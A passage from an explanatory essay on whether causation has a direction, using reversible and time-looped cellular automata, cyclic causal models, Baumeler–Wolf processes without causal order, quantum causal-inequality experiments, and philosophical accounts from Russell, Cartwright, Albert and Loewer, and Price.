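Langton's ant, for example, moves around a grid of black and white cells, turning left or right according to the colour of the cell it is on, then flipping that colour and moving forward. Moreira and Gajardo represent the ant by a head cell and a tail cell next to each other. Swapping head and tail sends the ant back to the cell it has just left. That cell now has the opposite colour, so the ant turns the opposite way. It then retraces its entire path, undoing each colour flip.

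Some reversible automata are not time-symmetric. One example is the shift F, in which every cell copies its left neighbour, so the whole pattern slides to the right. Because H treats all cells alike, recoding and then sliding gives the same result as sliding and then recoding, so H ∘ F ∘ H equals F. Time symmetry would therefore require F to be its own inverse, but sliding right twice does not restore the original pattern. This asymmetry hardly amounts to a direction of cause and effect. The reversed history slides to the left, as the original would in a mirror, and the definition excludes the shift only because H is not allowed to reflect the grid.

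An automaton can lack this direction without losing computing power. Moreira and Gajardo show that any one-dimensional reversible automaton can be embedded in a time-symmetric one with two layers, where one layer follows the original rule and the other follows its inverse. Swapping the layers reverses time. Langton's ant, which is time-symmetric, can carry out any computation, so a world with time-symmetric laws can contain agents just as Life can. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* proposes reversible automata such as Critters as models for AI safety research.

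### Changing one cell in both directions

A very simple rule shows what happens to causation in such a world. Take a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, and write s(x,t) for the state of cell x at step t. The rule is

s(x,t+1) = s(x−1,t) XOR s(x+1,t) XOR s(x,t−1)

where the XOR of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Without the last term, this is the rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a row of students, each of whom wears a hat in the next class if exactly one of the two students beside her wears one now. The last term is Fredkin's addition.

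The all-zero history obeys the rule. Suppose someone sets cell 0 to 1 at step 0 and asks what difference this makes. The usual method, described in the Arbital article on causal decision theory, keeps every step before 0 fixed and runs the rule forwards. One can equally well keep every step after 0 fixed and run the rule backwards. The table lists the cells that are 1 in each case, and in a third history that obeys the rule throughout.

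| Step | Changed, then run forwards | Changed, then run backwards | Rule never broken, step −1 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | none | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| 2 | −2, 0, 2 | none | −2, 0, 2 |
| 1 | −1, 1 | none | −1, 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | none | −1, 1 | none |
| −2 | none | −2, 0, 2 | 0 |
| −3 | none | −3, −1, 1, 3 | −1, 1 |

Running the rule forwards from the change produces a triangle of alternating 0s and 1s that widens into the future, and running it backwards produces the same triangle upside down, widening into the past. Each run has only one possible result. Each history breaks the rule in exactly one place, just before the change in the forward case and just after it in the backward case. These are the two positions for Lewis's "miracle", and neither has an advantage here.

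The history in the last column contains no miracle. It is built by keeping the all-zero slice at step −1, changing cell 0 at step 0, and applying the rule in both directions from those two slices. The future is the same triangle as before, but the past also changes, starting with a single 1 at step −2. Keeping a different slice would not prevent the past from changing. Combining two lawful histories cell by cell with XOR always gives a third lawful history, so the difference between the changed history and the original also obeys the rule. If that difference were zero for two steps in a row, it would be zero everywhere. The changed history therefore differs from the original in at least one of every two consecutive slices, however far back one goes. The same argument applies to any starting history, not just the all-zero one.

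Turing Church's *Cellular automata, downward causation, and libertarian determinism* reports a similar experiment with Rule 37R, a reversible automaton. The blogger runs it for a while, flips one bit in a clump of cells that stands for a person making a free choice, and then runs it back to time zero. The automaton ends up in a different starting state from the original one.

The XOR rule has another symmetry. Moving every term to one side turns it into a condition on four cells of the block: the two neighbours of cell x at step t, and cell x itself one step earlier and one step later. An even number of these must be 1. The condition treats left, right, earlier and later in the same way, so one could also fill in the block sideways, from two adjacent columns. *Statistical equilibrium in deterministic cellular automata* (2015) describes a case where turning the block makes a difference. The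 students' hat rule is irreversible, since a row with no hats and a row in which everybody wears one both lead to a row with none. But exchanging time and space in its histories turns them into the histories of a reversible and time-symmetric automaton, so whether that block has a direction depends on which axis one calls time.

### Does the smaller neighbourhood mark the direction?

A reversible rule might still be simpler in one direction. For example, a cell's new state may depend on two cells, while recovering its old state requires nine. This suggests that causes run in the direction in which the rule has the smaller neighbourhood. The criterion is attractive because it uses only the laws and doesn't require deciding beforehand which end of a history is the beginning. It also gives the expected answer for Life, which has no backward rule.

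The inverse of a reversible automaton can depend on many more cells than the original rule, as Kari (2011) points out in *Linear Algebra Based Bounds for One-Dimensional Cellular Automata*. If a one-dimensional reversible automaton has n states and its rule depends on m consecutive cells, its inverse depends on at most n^(m−1) − 1 cells, according to Kari's slides *On the inverse of reversible CA*, which credit the bound to work with Eugen Czeizler. For m = 2 the bound is n − 1, and some automata reach it. A rule with ten states that depends on two cells may therefore have an inverse that depends on nine.

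In two dimensions, no program can compute a bound on the size of the inverse for every reversible rule. Toffoli and Margolus give a mechanical test of whether two rules are inverses of each other. If a program could compute this bound, one could run the test on every candidate inverse up to the maximum size and so decide whether any given rule is reversible, which Kari proved impossible. Kapytka constructs two-dimensional automata whose inverses must be exponentially large even on grids of bounded size.

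But the criterion gives no direction for the XOR rule, which has the same neighbourhood in both directions. It also gives none for the shift, which depends on one cell either way, or for Patt's rule, which is its own inverse. Ties are common. Wolfram Science's *Inverse [cellular automaton] rules* notes that the inverse of a reversible rule most often needs no more neighbours than the rule itself.

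Where the criterion does give an answer, the answer can depend on how one describes the cells. Suppose each cell holds three bits, a, b and c, and the rule is:

- a stays the same.
- b flips if the right-hand neighbour's a is 1.
- c flips if the right-hand neighbour's b is 1.

The forward rule updates each cell from two cells, itself and its right-hand neighbour. To recover c, the inverse rule must work out the neighbour's old b, which depends on the a of the cell beyond. The inverse needs three cells, so by the criterion, causes run forwards.

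We can also describe the same world with a different third bit, d, which equals c XOR the right-hand neighbour's b. This loses no information, because c equals d XOR that same b. Going forwards, d flips if exactly one of the neighbour's b and the a of the cell beyond it is 1, so the forward rule now depends on three cells. Going backwards, d flips if the neighbour's current b is 1, so the inverse depends on only two. The criterion now implies that causes run backwards, although the world has the same histories as before. The change from c to d is a recoding H of the kind that Moreira and Gajardo require, so this automaton is time-symmetric even though its two neighbourhoods differ in size.

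It seems hard to defend the view that the cells are the real constituents of the world and only one of the two descriptions gives their true states, because both descriptions are local and each translates into the other by looking one cell to the right. Arrighi and Nesme (2012) prove in *A simple block representation of reversible cellular automata with time-symmetry* that a circuit of reversible operations can reproduce any reversible automaton, and that this way of writing the laws is time-symmetric. This is another reason to attribute a difference in neighbourhood size to the description. The difference may still matter to someone doing the calculations, but it is poor evidence about what causes what.

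### Are there causes at the level of cells?

If the laws of a reversible automaton provide no direction, it may be a mistake to look for causes at the level of cells. Readers of the forum LessWrong debated this, starting in late 2012, under the essay *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn't*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, refused to define anything fundamental in terms of the do() operation, arguing that counterfactual universes don't exist and that "there is no do() in physics". He still held that physics has causality, because what happens at a point depends on its immediate surroundings a moment earlier. In his view, experiments connect random numbers to a particular causal arrow and never gain access to an alternative universe.

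One commenter objected that the laws of physics have no direction when considered as logical relations, so it makes little sense to treat causality as basic. Yudkowsky asked why, if causality is nothing special, everything in the known universe is made of it rather than of logical relations in general, which would also allow devices for travelling back in time. The commenter replied that one could equally ask why space has three dimensions. The XOR world supports the objection. Every cell depends only on nearby cells, as in the local structure Yudkowsky described, but this structure looks the same towards the past as towards the future, so the absence of time travel does not give a world's laws a direction.

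Another commenter brought in cellular automata directly. Suppose that by the year 2100 physicists have discovered that the universe is one, and have built instruments that can set individual cells. The commenter took it that each cell's state is caused by its own and its neighbours' states one step before. But one could apparently predict every experiment without do(), using only ordinary probability:

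1. Start with a uniform distribution over the states of all cells at all steps.
2. Condition on the rule, which removes every history that breaks it.
3. Condition on whatever is known about the experiment, including the instrument that sets a cell.

A defender of interventions, the approach associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, replied that whether an automaton has a causal direction depends on how closely one looks. At the level of the rules, there are no agents with "actuators", no do() and no causality. At a coarser level, there are agents who act on their surroundings, and do() is useful to them in the way addition and derivatives are. The defender added that probabilities alone cannot determine the direction of causation, because a chain in which a causes b and b causes c fits the same probabilities as the reverse chain.

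The commenter's recipe gives different results in different worlds. On a finite Life grid, each first slice has exactly one history, so after step 2 all first slices are equally likely and their cells are independent. The cells of the last slice are not independent, because Garden of Eden states have probability zero there. Life's direction shows up in the probabilities without any do(), which counts against the claim that there is no causality at the level of rules. In the XOR world, each pair of consecutive slices belongs to exactly one history, so all pairs are equally likely at every time step and the probabilities are the same when time is reversed. The defender seems to be right about that world, because a cell can just as well be called the effect of later cells as of earlier ones.

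Describing an automaton at a coarser level does not by itself settle which way its causes run. The commenter imagined a flat experiment surrounded by empty cells in a three-dimensional grid, so that an instrument could reach in through the third dimension, change one cell and reveal the direction of causation. In a time-symmetric automaton, the instrument sends a signal across the gap that changes the experiment's state. The reversed history is just as lawful, and in it a signal arrives at the altered experiment and returns it to its original state. Concluding that the signal changed what came later requires assuming that the experiment's earlier state would have been the same without it. The automaton's rule does not guarantee this. A starting state of unusually low entropy might, but that would be a fact about one moment in the world's history rather than about its laws.

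## What happens in a world whose events cannot be computed in order?

One can compute the XOR world from either end, and neither order is better. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Causal Universes* (2012) describes a variant of Life in which no order works. The grid is four cells by four, and there are only three time steps. Every cell follows the Life rule, except that at step 2 the cell in the second row and second column copies its own state from step 3.

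Computing that cell's state at step 3 requires its state at step 2, which in turn requires its state at step 3. A causal graph of this world would therefore contain a cycle, with one arrow from the cell at step 2 to the same cell at step 3 and another arrow back. Because of this cycle, no list of events puts every cause before its effects.

A time machine that changes the past would be much easier to simulate than Yudkowsky's altered Life. The computer saves the state of the world at eight o'clock. When somebody travels back from nine to eight, it reloads that state, adds the traveller and continues. Events may seem circular to the people inside, but the computer works through them in a definite order. In the altered Life, there is only one version of step 2, so the cell has one state at step 2 and one at step 3, and the two must match.

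His solution is to search through every candidate history. A slice takes 16 bits to write down, so a history takes 48, and there are 2^48 candidates, or about 281 trillion. A computer can check them all and discard any that break a rule anywhere, which leaves the consistent histories. In this search, the Life rule and the time-travel rule are both conditions on the whole block of slices.

For a loop this small, it is quicker to take each of the 65,536 possible first slices, guess the cell's state at step 2, run the rule forwards, and check whether step 3 matches the guess. This takes only 131,072 runs, but each extra looped cell doubles the number of guesses.

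### Two histories, one or none

The first slice determines every other cell at step 2, including the looped cell's eight neighbours. If exactly two of those neighbours are alive, the Life rule leaves the looped cell unchanged at step 3, so either state at step 2 is consistent. If three are alive, the cell is alive at step 3 whatever it was before, so it must also be alive at step 2. With any other number, it is dead at step 3, so it must be dead at step 2. With this loop, every first slice therefore has at least one consistent history.

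A blinker illustrates the case with two histories. Suppose that at step 1 it lies horizontally with its middle on the looped cell, and the rest of the grid is empty. At step 2 the looped cell has two live neighbours, one above it and one below. If the looped cell is alive, the blinker carries on as usual. If it is dead, the blinker has the hole that needed one of Lewis's miracles in ordinary Life, and the grid is empty at step 3. Both histories obey every rule, and neither the laws nor the first slice determines which one occurs.

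Now suppose the looped cell takes the opposite of its state at step 3.

| Live neighbours at step 2 | Cell at step 3 | Consistent states at step 2 if the loop copies | Consistent states at step 2 if the loop reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | same as at step 2 | live or dead | none |
| Three | live | live | dead |
| Any other number | dead | dead | live |

With two live neighbours, the reversing loop applies a NOT rule to a single cell, which must be alive exactly when it is dead. No history satisfies this, so a world with this loop cannot start with a blinker in that position. While ordinary Life has slices that no earlier slice could produce, this world also has first slices that no later slice can follow.

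Physicists who study time travel in general relativity call the demand for a single consistent history the Novikov self-consistency principle. One reader of *Causal Universes* argued that the principle is trivial, because the theory allows only one thing to happen at each point in space and time. On this view, the time traveller's grandfather seems to be both alive and dead only because people imagine going round the loop a second time. Each cell in the Life grid likewise has only one state at each step. This means any history must be consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that a history exists, as the reversing loop shows.

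### Causal models with loops

Statisticians had met the same difficulty without time travel. In many systems two quantities influence each other, and a model that describes only the equilibrium where they settle has arrows in both directions. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) analyzes causal models with such loops. The model is still a set of equations with some random inputs, but we can no longer solve them one at a time. A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies all the equations together, just as a consistent history satisfies all the rules of its world.

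An acyclic model always has exactly one solution for each setting of its random inputs. A cyclic one may have several, or none. In one of their examples, x and y are real numbers, e is a random input, and the equations are:

- x = y − y² + e²
- y = x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x² = e², so x can be e or −e. Without the y² term, the first equation becomes x = y + e², and the two equations have no solution unless e is zero.

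Interventions cause further trouble, because they can create or destroy solutions. Bongers and colleagues give this model, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are independent random inputs with a normal distribution:

- x₁ = x₂ + e₁
- x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂
- x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

The model has one solution, in which x₂ = e₂ + e₃ and the other two variables follow. The intervention do(x₃ = 1) replaces the third equation. The first two equations can then both hold only if e₁ + e₂ = −1, which has probability zero, so the altered model has no solution. Adding do(x₂ = 1) replaces the second equation too, and the model again has a solution, with x₁ = 1 + e₁.

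Interventions have similar effects in the looped Life worlds. Setting the looped cell itself at step 2 cuts the loop, and the rest of the history follows in order. Setting one of its neighbours can leave no consistent history, or more than one. Suppose the loop reverses and the cell has three live neighbours at step 2, so there is exactly one consistent history. Killing one of those neighbours leaves two live neighbours and no consistent history. Causal decision theory values an act by averaging over what would happen under an intervention, and here there are no outcomes to average over. If the loop copies instead, the same intervention leaves two consistent histories, and applying the theory requires a probability for each.

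*Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) gives a general probability rule for models that lack a unique solution. It maps a cyclic model to acyclic ones with post-selection (keeping only the runs that end in a specified way). In the looped Life world, one could pick the first slice at random, toss a coin for the looped cell's state at step 2, run the rule forwards, and discard every run in which step 3 disagrees with the coin. If the loop copies, a first slice with two consistent histories becomes twice as probable as a first slice with one. If the loop reverses, first slices that lead to a contradiction get probability zero. In both cases, a rule about steps 2 and 3 changes the probabilities at step 1.

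These weights matter for a well-known idea about computing with time loops. A machine receives from its own future a proposed answer to a problem and checks it. If the answer is right, the machine sends it back in time unchanged. If it is wrong, the machine sends back the next answer on a list of candidates. Only a right answer is consistent, so the machine finds it with a single check. Yudkowsky notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has shown that a computer with time loops could quickly solve problems that need only a modest amount of memory but possibly an astronomical number of steps.

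However, a reader of *Causal Universes* objected that a history in which the machine malfunctions and sends back a wrong answer is also consistent. Suppose only one of 2^100 possible answers is right and all start with equal weight. The right one will dominate only if the chance of such a malfunction is well below one in 2^100. The reader estimated that a supercomputer performs about 2^70 operations in two weeks. Even if it were a billion times more reliable than anyone has demonstrated, it could handle problems of only about 100 bits. In practice, a time loop might be more likely to produce an otherwise improbable breakdown than the right answer.

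### Loops that survive any choice

All of these loops work for some operations and fail for others. Baumeler and Wolf (2015), in *Device-independent test of causal order and relations to fixed-points*, asked which loops would remain consistent whatever anyone did inside them. In their framework, each party sits in a closed laboratory, receives something from the environment once, does anything it likes with it, and gives something back once. Baumeler and Wolf don't assume that the parties act in any particular order, and what each party receives may depend on what all of them give back, including its own output. They proved that such an environment is logically consistent if and only if every choice of operations has exactly one fixed point, meaning a set of values that the environment and the parties together reproduce.

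With one party and one bit, requiring exactly one consistent value whatever the party does rules out every loop. *The space of logically consistent classical processes without causal order* (Baumeler and Wolf, 2015) gives the simplest example, an environment that returns whatever bit the party sends. Both 0 and 1 are consistent if the party sends on the bit it receives, and neither is if the party flips it first. The only deterministic environments left are those that give the party a constant bit.

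With two parties and one bit each, there are 12 consistent deterministic environments, and in each at least one party receives a constant bit. That party can go first, so an ordinary sequence of events can reproduce every one of these environments.

With three parties, this is no longer true. In Baumeler and Wolf's example, parties A, B and C each send and receive one bit, and the environment works as follows:

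- A receives 1 if C sends 1 and B sends 0, and otherwise receives 0.
- B receives 1 if A sends 1 and C sends 0, and otherwise receives 0.
- C receives 1 if B sends 1 and A sends 0, and otherwise receives 0.

The bit each party receives depends on the bits the other two send, so none of them can go first. Each party can copy its bit, reverse it, always send 0 or always send 1. That makes 64 combinations for the three parties, and each combination has exactly one consistent history.

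Any two of the three conditions conflict. For example, A receives 1 only if C sends 1, while B receives 1 only if C sends 0. At most one party therefore receives 1. The bits that the parties would send if they received 0 can be arranged in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A. If all three bits are the same, none of the conditions holds, so everyone receives 0 and the history is consistent. Otherwise, a 0 is followed by a 1 at exactly one place on the circle, and the party after that pair receives 1. If A would send 0 and B would send 1, for instance, C receives 1. Whatever C then sends, A and B still receive 0, because A would need B to send 0 and B would need A to send 1. This history is consistent, and no other history is.

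No paradox arises even if three parties each send the opposite of the bit they receive. Each receives 0 and sends 1, and when all three send 1, each receives 0.

The parties could use this environment to win a game that they couldn't reliably win in any fixed order. A referee gives each party a random bit and asks what the environment's rule would return to that party for those three bits. Each party sends its bit to the environment and reports what it receives, so all three answers are always right. In a fixed order, whoever goes first knows nothing about the other two bits. The right answer for that party is 1 a quarter of the time, so its best guess is 0. The group therefore wins at most three-quarters of the games.

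Randomness allows stranger environments. Suppose the environment passes bits in a circle from party to party, leaving them unchanged in half of all runs and flipping every bit in the other half. Neither version is consistent on its own. When all three parties copy their bits, the unchanged version has two consistent histories and the flipped version has none, so the probabilities add up to one only if the mixture is exactly equal. Baumeler and Wolf consider this fine-tuning unnatural. For three parties with one bit each, they counted 710,760 basic environments that can be mixed to produce all the others. Only 744 are deterministic, and the rest are all fine-tuned in this way.

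The looped cell in Life would fail Baumeler and Wolf's test, since anything that reversed the cell between steps 2 and 3 could leave the world without a history. But their test may be stricter than a cellular automaton requires, because it lets the parties carry out any operation, while an agent made of cells can only do what the rule produces. A loop through such an agent only has to be consistent with the agents that actually occur. An agent that would send back the opposite of what it received could not occur in such a loop, so it is unclear what choosing means in such a world.

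### Quantum versions and what experiments have shown

Baumeler and Wolf's framework is the classical counterpart of an earlier one from quantum physics. In *Quantum correlations with no causal order*, Oreshkov, Costa and Brukner (2011) assumed that ordinary quantum theory holds inside each laboratory but assumed no order between laboratories. A "process matrix" describes everything outside the laboratories. It must give valid probabilities for every operation the parties might carry out, and this requirement excludes the paradoxical loops.

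In the quantum setting, two parties are enough to violate a causal inequality, which is a limit that holds in any definite causal order. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a random bit, and a third random bit decides which of them must guess the other's. In any fixed order, at least one of them acts without information from the other and can only guess at random when asked, so they succeed at most 75 per cent of the time. With a suitable process matrix, they would succeed about 85 per cent of the time.

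Whether anything in nature exceeds those limits is a separate question. Laboratory work has concentrated on the quantum switch, in which a particle passes through two operations and a second quantum system controls their order. If the second system is in a superposition, the order is too. But *Experimental device-independent certification of indefinite causal order* (2025) notes that the switch cannot violate the usual causal inequalities, including the one in Alice and Bob's game. Researchers have instead turned to a newer inequality that adds another party and some assumptions.

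Three experiments reported violations of inequalities of this newer kind in 2025. *Experimental device-independent certification of indefinite causal order* reported exceeding the limit by 24 standard deviations, assuming that relativity's limits on causal influence hold and that the experimenters choose their settings freely. *Towards an Experimental Device-Independent Verification of Indefinite Causal Order* describes its test as the first of its type but acknowledges loopholes. *Experimental violation of a Bell-like inequality for causal order* identifies the main loophole. Each laboratory has to accept photons for an extended period, during which the two laboratories whose order is in question could influence each other in both directions. This ordinary two-way signalling could produce the same statistics.

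The problem was still open in 2026. *Certifying closed labs in device-independent tests of indefinite causality* (2026) proposes extra experimental components to close the loophole and calls certification that requires no trust in the equipment "elusive". The 24 standard deviations make a statistical fluke very unlikely but don't address the loophole. So far the experiments support superpositions of two ordinary orders, and nobody has built anything like the three-party loop.

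### Could such a world be real?

Our universe seems to have no time loops. In *Causal Universes*, Yudkowsky argues that this would be surprising if all worlds with consistent rules were equally real, because only a tiny minority of them can be computed in order. He suggests that perhaps only causal universes can be real, or that only they can contain conscious beings.

Yudkowsky illustrates the puzzle with a far larger automaton, big enough to contain people, whose rules include time loops. A computer lists every possible history and marks the consistent ones. Some of the marked histories would describe people who remember travelling in time. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether their experiences would be real, or whether marking the history would play any part in making them real. He is also wary of his own suggestion. Someone who had insisted that reality must be a finite causal graph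 would have ruled out modern physics, in which space is continuous. And anyone who gives non-causal worlds a probability of exactly zero could never change their mind, even after seeing a working time machine.

Several readers thought the absence of time loops needed no such explanation. They argued that intelligence is useful only where events are fairly predictable, so intelligent beings will find themselves in orderly worlds whatever other worlds exist. This explains why the world is not chaotic, but not why it has no loops at all, because intelligence could presumably evolve in a world that had a few time machines and was otherwise like ours.

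Another reader proposed weighting worlds by their simplicity, on the grounds that causal worlds are much easier to compute. But a world that takes a long time to compute can still have a short description. The looped Life world takes a great deal of time to search, yet its rules are only one sentence longer than those of ordinary Life, so a weighting by description length, like the one AIXI uses, would barely penalise it. The proposal works only if the weighting also counts running time, which would require a reason to think that worlds that take longer to compute are less likely to be real.

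One reader raised a more technical objection, that the looped world does have an acyclic graph. The search generates all the candidate futures, tests them and selects one, in that order, so one can draw a graph in which the time traveller's arrival depends on the entire set of candidates. According to this reader, the world lacks locality rather than causality, because a single event has an enormous number of causes. Others replied that the search might leave several consistent futures or none, whereas an ordinary simulation always has exactly one continuation. They also asked why a process that could select histories by any criterion would keep only those that look like time travel. These replies seem right. The graph describes the order in which a computer examines histories, and a different search program would examine them in a different order without changing anything in the world.

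## Why do agents see causes running from past to future if the laws do not?

Like the XOR rule, the basic laws of our universe work essentially as well backwards as forwards. Yet people remember only the past and plan only for the future. In *On the Notion of Cause*, Russell (1912) argued that such laws contain no causes. He used the example of gravity. Given the positions of a group of bodies at any two instants, the equations determine their positions at every other instant, earlier or later, much as two consecutive slices determine a whole history of the XOR world. The future therefore determines the past in the same sense as the reverse, and the calculation contains no cause or effect, "merely a formula".

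Russell answered the objection that people can change the future but not the past by calling it a tautology, because an effect is by definition later than its cause. He added that present wishes depend on the past, so if they were different, the past would have been different too. The flipped cell in the XOR world supports this point, since no lawful history combines the flip with the original past. Russell thought people feel differently about past and future mainly because they remember only the past. He called the direction of memory an accident and did not explain it.

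### Strategies that work and strategies that fail

Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, agrees that nobody can derive causes from the equations of physics, which she describes as laws of association that give how often one thing occurs with another. But she argues that people need causes to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. An insurance company once wrote to her that its policyholders live longer on average than other companies' customers, but that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. French canal builders found that spraying swamps with oil checks malaria and that burying contaminated blankets does not. Cartwright holds that whether a strategy works is an objective fact, independent of what anyone believes or wants.

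Associations can even point the wrong way. Suppose that smoking causes heart disease, exercise prevents it, and smokers happen to exercise more. These invented figures give the number of people with heart disease in each group:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 8 of 80 | 1 of 20 |
| People who do not | 8 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| Everyone | 16 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

Smokers do better in the total row but worse in both rows above it. Cartwright's rule is that C causes E if and only if C makes E more likely in every group whose members are alike in all other causes of E. The rule mentions causes on both sides of the "if and only if", so it does not reduce them to associations. She accepts that two worlds could share every association and differ in their causal laws. Ismael and Price, in *Two Bits of Noûs From 1979*, compare her argument to the case for CDT over EDT.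 Buying the insurance policy would be good news about one's lifespan, just as going without a banana was good news for Cheryl.

This is a strong argument that agents need the distinction. But an agent in a time-symmetric automaton would need it too, and the automaton's rule does not determine which way causes run, so something else about that world must determine it.

### An ordered beginning

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer trace the asymmetry to how the universe began. *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (Wolpert and Kipper, 2024) describes Albert and Loewer's account as combining time-symmetric laws with two assumptions. The first, the Past Hypothesis, is that the very early universe had extremely low entropy, where entropy measures how many detailed states fit the same coarse description. The second is that all detailed states compatible with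 that beginning are equally probable.

A small reversible world shows what the Past Hypothesis adds. A box holds ten particles, numbered 0 to 9, each in the left or right half. At each step, a row of digits slides past the box by one place, and the particle whose number arrives switches sides. Switching that particle back and sliding the row the other way undoes the step.

Suppose an agent sees seven particles on the left. If all arrangements and all digits are equally likely, the next digit has a 70 per cent chance of naming a particle on the left, which would leave six there, and a 30 per cent chance of naming one on the right, which would make eight. Running the rule backwards gives the same probabilities for the previous step. The agent should therefore conclude that the particles were probably more evenly spread a moment ago, which is like concluding that a half-melted block of ice was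 more melted five minutes ago.

Now suppose all ten particles began on the left at step 0 and the agent sees seven there at step 3. Of the 1,000 possible sequences of three digits, only the 720 with no repeated digit lead to this result. In every one of them, eight particles were on the left at step 2.

| Assumptions | Number on the left one step earlier | Number on the left one step later |
|---|---|---|
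| Rule and equal probabilities | 6 (70%) or 8 (30%) | 6 (70%) or 8 (30%) |
| The same, plus an ordered start | 8 (certain) | 6 (70%) or 8 (30%) |

The ordered start also makes the box a record of past digits. If particles 2, 5 and 9 are on the right at step 3, the first three digits were 2, 5 and 9 in some order, which leaves only six of the 1,000 possible sequences. All 1,000 remain possible for the next three digits. Without the ordered start, the box would contain no information about past digits either, because the particles could have started anywhere.

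Influence runs in the opposite direction from records. If the digit that arrives at step 3 is changed from 9 to 4, and the other digits and the ordered start are kept the same, the box is unchanged at steps 0, 1 and 2 and different at every step from 3 onwards. Russell was right that the past must also differ, since the 4 was already in the row on its way to the box. But it differs by only one digit among many, and nobody watching the box would have noticed. If all ten particles are instead on the left at the last step, the same change alters the box at the steps before the digit arrives and leaves the later steps unchanged. The rule is the same in both cases, so the direction of influence depends on whether the world is ordered at its first step or its last.

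Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*, makes this point more generally. With a low-entropy beginning, the coarse present state screens off correlations with the past, so anyone who knows that coarse state learns nothing more about the past from the rest of the present state. The asymmetry appears only at that coarse level. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (2024) finds a similar pattern in a family of reversible toy worlds with a special initial condition, but reverses the usual order of explanation by deriving the growth of entropy and the direction of records from the causal direction.

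### The standpoint of a deliberating agent

Price (2005), in *Causal Perspectivalism*, argues that causal concepts depend on the situation of whoever uses them. Roughly, B is an effect of A if, from an agent's perspective, doing A is a means of bringing about B. In earlier work with Peter Menzies, Price compared causation to colour, which depends partly on how human eyes work. When people make decisions, they know much more about the past than about the future, so they hold the past fixed and treat the future as what their choices can affect. As his "trump card", Price considers a region of the universe where entropy decreases in our direction of time. Creatures there would deliberate in the opposite direction and call our effects causes.

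Both accounts predict that an agent in the box world with an ordered start will have records of earlier steps, deliberate about later ones, and regard the arriving digits as causes of how the particles are arranged afterwards. The accounts differ over a box with no agent near it. On the statistical account, the digits still affect only later arrangements. On Price's account, the probabilities are just as lopsided, but calling one side the cause means describing the box as a deliberating agent would use it.

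James Woodward, who defends an interventionist theory of causation, objects that this view makes causes depend on people. He holds that once someone has chosen the variables, the causal relations between them are objective. Price replies that the idea of an intervention already contains the agent's viewpoint. DeWitt argues that Price's case rests on an unacceptable premise, and that human concerns can guide how we identify causes while the causal relation itself stays objective. The box example gives Woodward and DeWitt some support, because once one knows where the ordered end is, one can calculate which arrangements change with a digit.

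### A machine that learns what causes what

Price's standpoint need not be a human one. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe a minimal machine that would have it, and Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, use the machine to answer the charge that causes would depend on people. The machine draws on an outside source of energy to stay out of thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, and it has three working parts:

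- The sensor waits in a low-energy ready state. When something outside pushes it into its high-energy state, the world does work on it, and its free energy (the energy available to do work) rises.
- The actuator waits in a high-energy ready state. When a signal inside the machine triggers it, it does work on the world and its free energy falls.
- The learning machine copies each record of what the actuator did, predicts what the sensor will register, compares the prediction with the sensor's actual record, and adjusts itself when the two disagree.

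In Milburn and Shrapnel's example, the machine fires particles at a distant hill. Low-energy particles come back, while high-energy ones go over the top. Each returning particle counts as a reward. At first the machine fires both kinds equally often, so its record of actions has one bit of entropy per particle. As it learns, it switches almost entirely to low-energy particles, and the entropy falls nearly to zero. An outside observer would notice only that the far side of the hill is heating up more slowly, but the machine's internal records also contain a learned link between firing at low energy and getting particles back.

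How much experience this takes depends on how many hypotheses are open. Suppose the machine has two switches and one sensor, and the world determines the sensor's reading from the switches. There are 16 possible rules, including XOR. By a standard result in learning theory, the number of trials N should satisfy

N ≥ (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + ln 16)

where ε is the error rate the machine can tolerate and δ is the chance of ending up with a worse rule. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 148 trials are enough.

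All three parts consume energy. Random jolts keep knocking the sensor and actuator out of their ready states, and resetting them releases heat. Learning lowers the entropy of the machine's output, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the machine loses. In a reversible automaton, the equivalent of heat would be information carried off into other cells. An eater that swallowed a glider, for example, would have to leave remains somewhere.

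Evans and colleagues argue that this dissipation fixes the direction in which the machine ascribes causes. A sensor must start in its ready state, and it then records whatever disturbed it. An actuator must start with stored energy, and its effects then spread with the energy it releases. The machine can therefore affect only what lies downstream of its actuator, in the direction of increasing entropy, and can detect only what lies upstream of its sensor. Every link it learns runs from an action to a later sensation. Machines with the same kinds of parts and the same entropy gradient will agree about causes even if no humans exist, which is a decent answer to the complaint about people.

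If the whole process is reversed in time, the machine still finds causes running from past to future. In Milburn and Shrapnel's equations, time reversal turns each sensor into an actuator and each actuator into a sensor. In the example with the hill, the region beyond it now emits particles instead of absorbing them. The machine still gets back every low-energy particle it fires, so the link it has learned is unchanged, though a high-energy particle occasionally arrives from far away. Milburn and Shrapnel speculate that no agent could work out from this kind of learning which way time runs in the universe as a whole.

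### Why memory reaches only the past

The machine needs a memory, and Russell had treated the direction of memory as an accident. Wolpert and Kipper explain that direction by comparing two ways a system's present state can contain information about the outside world at another time.

Someone who knows which program a computer is running can use the contents of one part of its memory to work out what another part held earlier or will hold later. This requires knowing nearly everything that could interfere. In the box world, an agent that could read the approaching digits would similarly know the future in detail.

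Inferring a past walk from footprints on a beach requires much less knowledge. An observer only has to see the prints and know that the tide had smoothed the sand before someone walked there. The tide raises the combined entropy of sea and sand as it turns many different patterns into one smooth surface. Such processes run only towards higher total entropy, so the smooth beach always lies in the past, and so does the walk that left the prints. The smooth beach is the ready state of this memory, as the ordered start is for the box.

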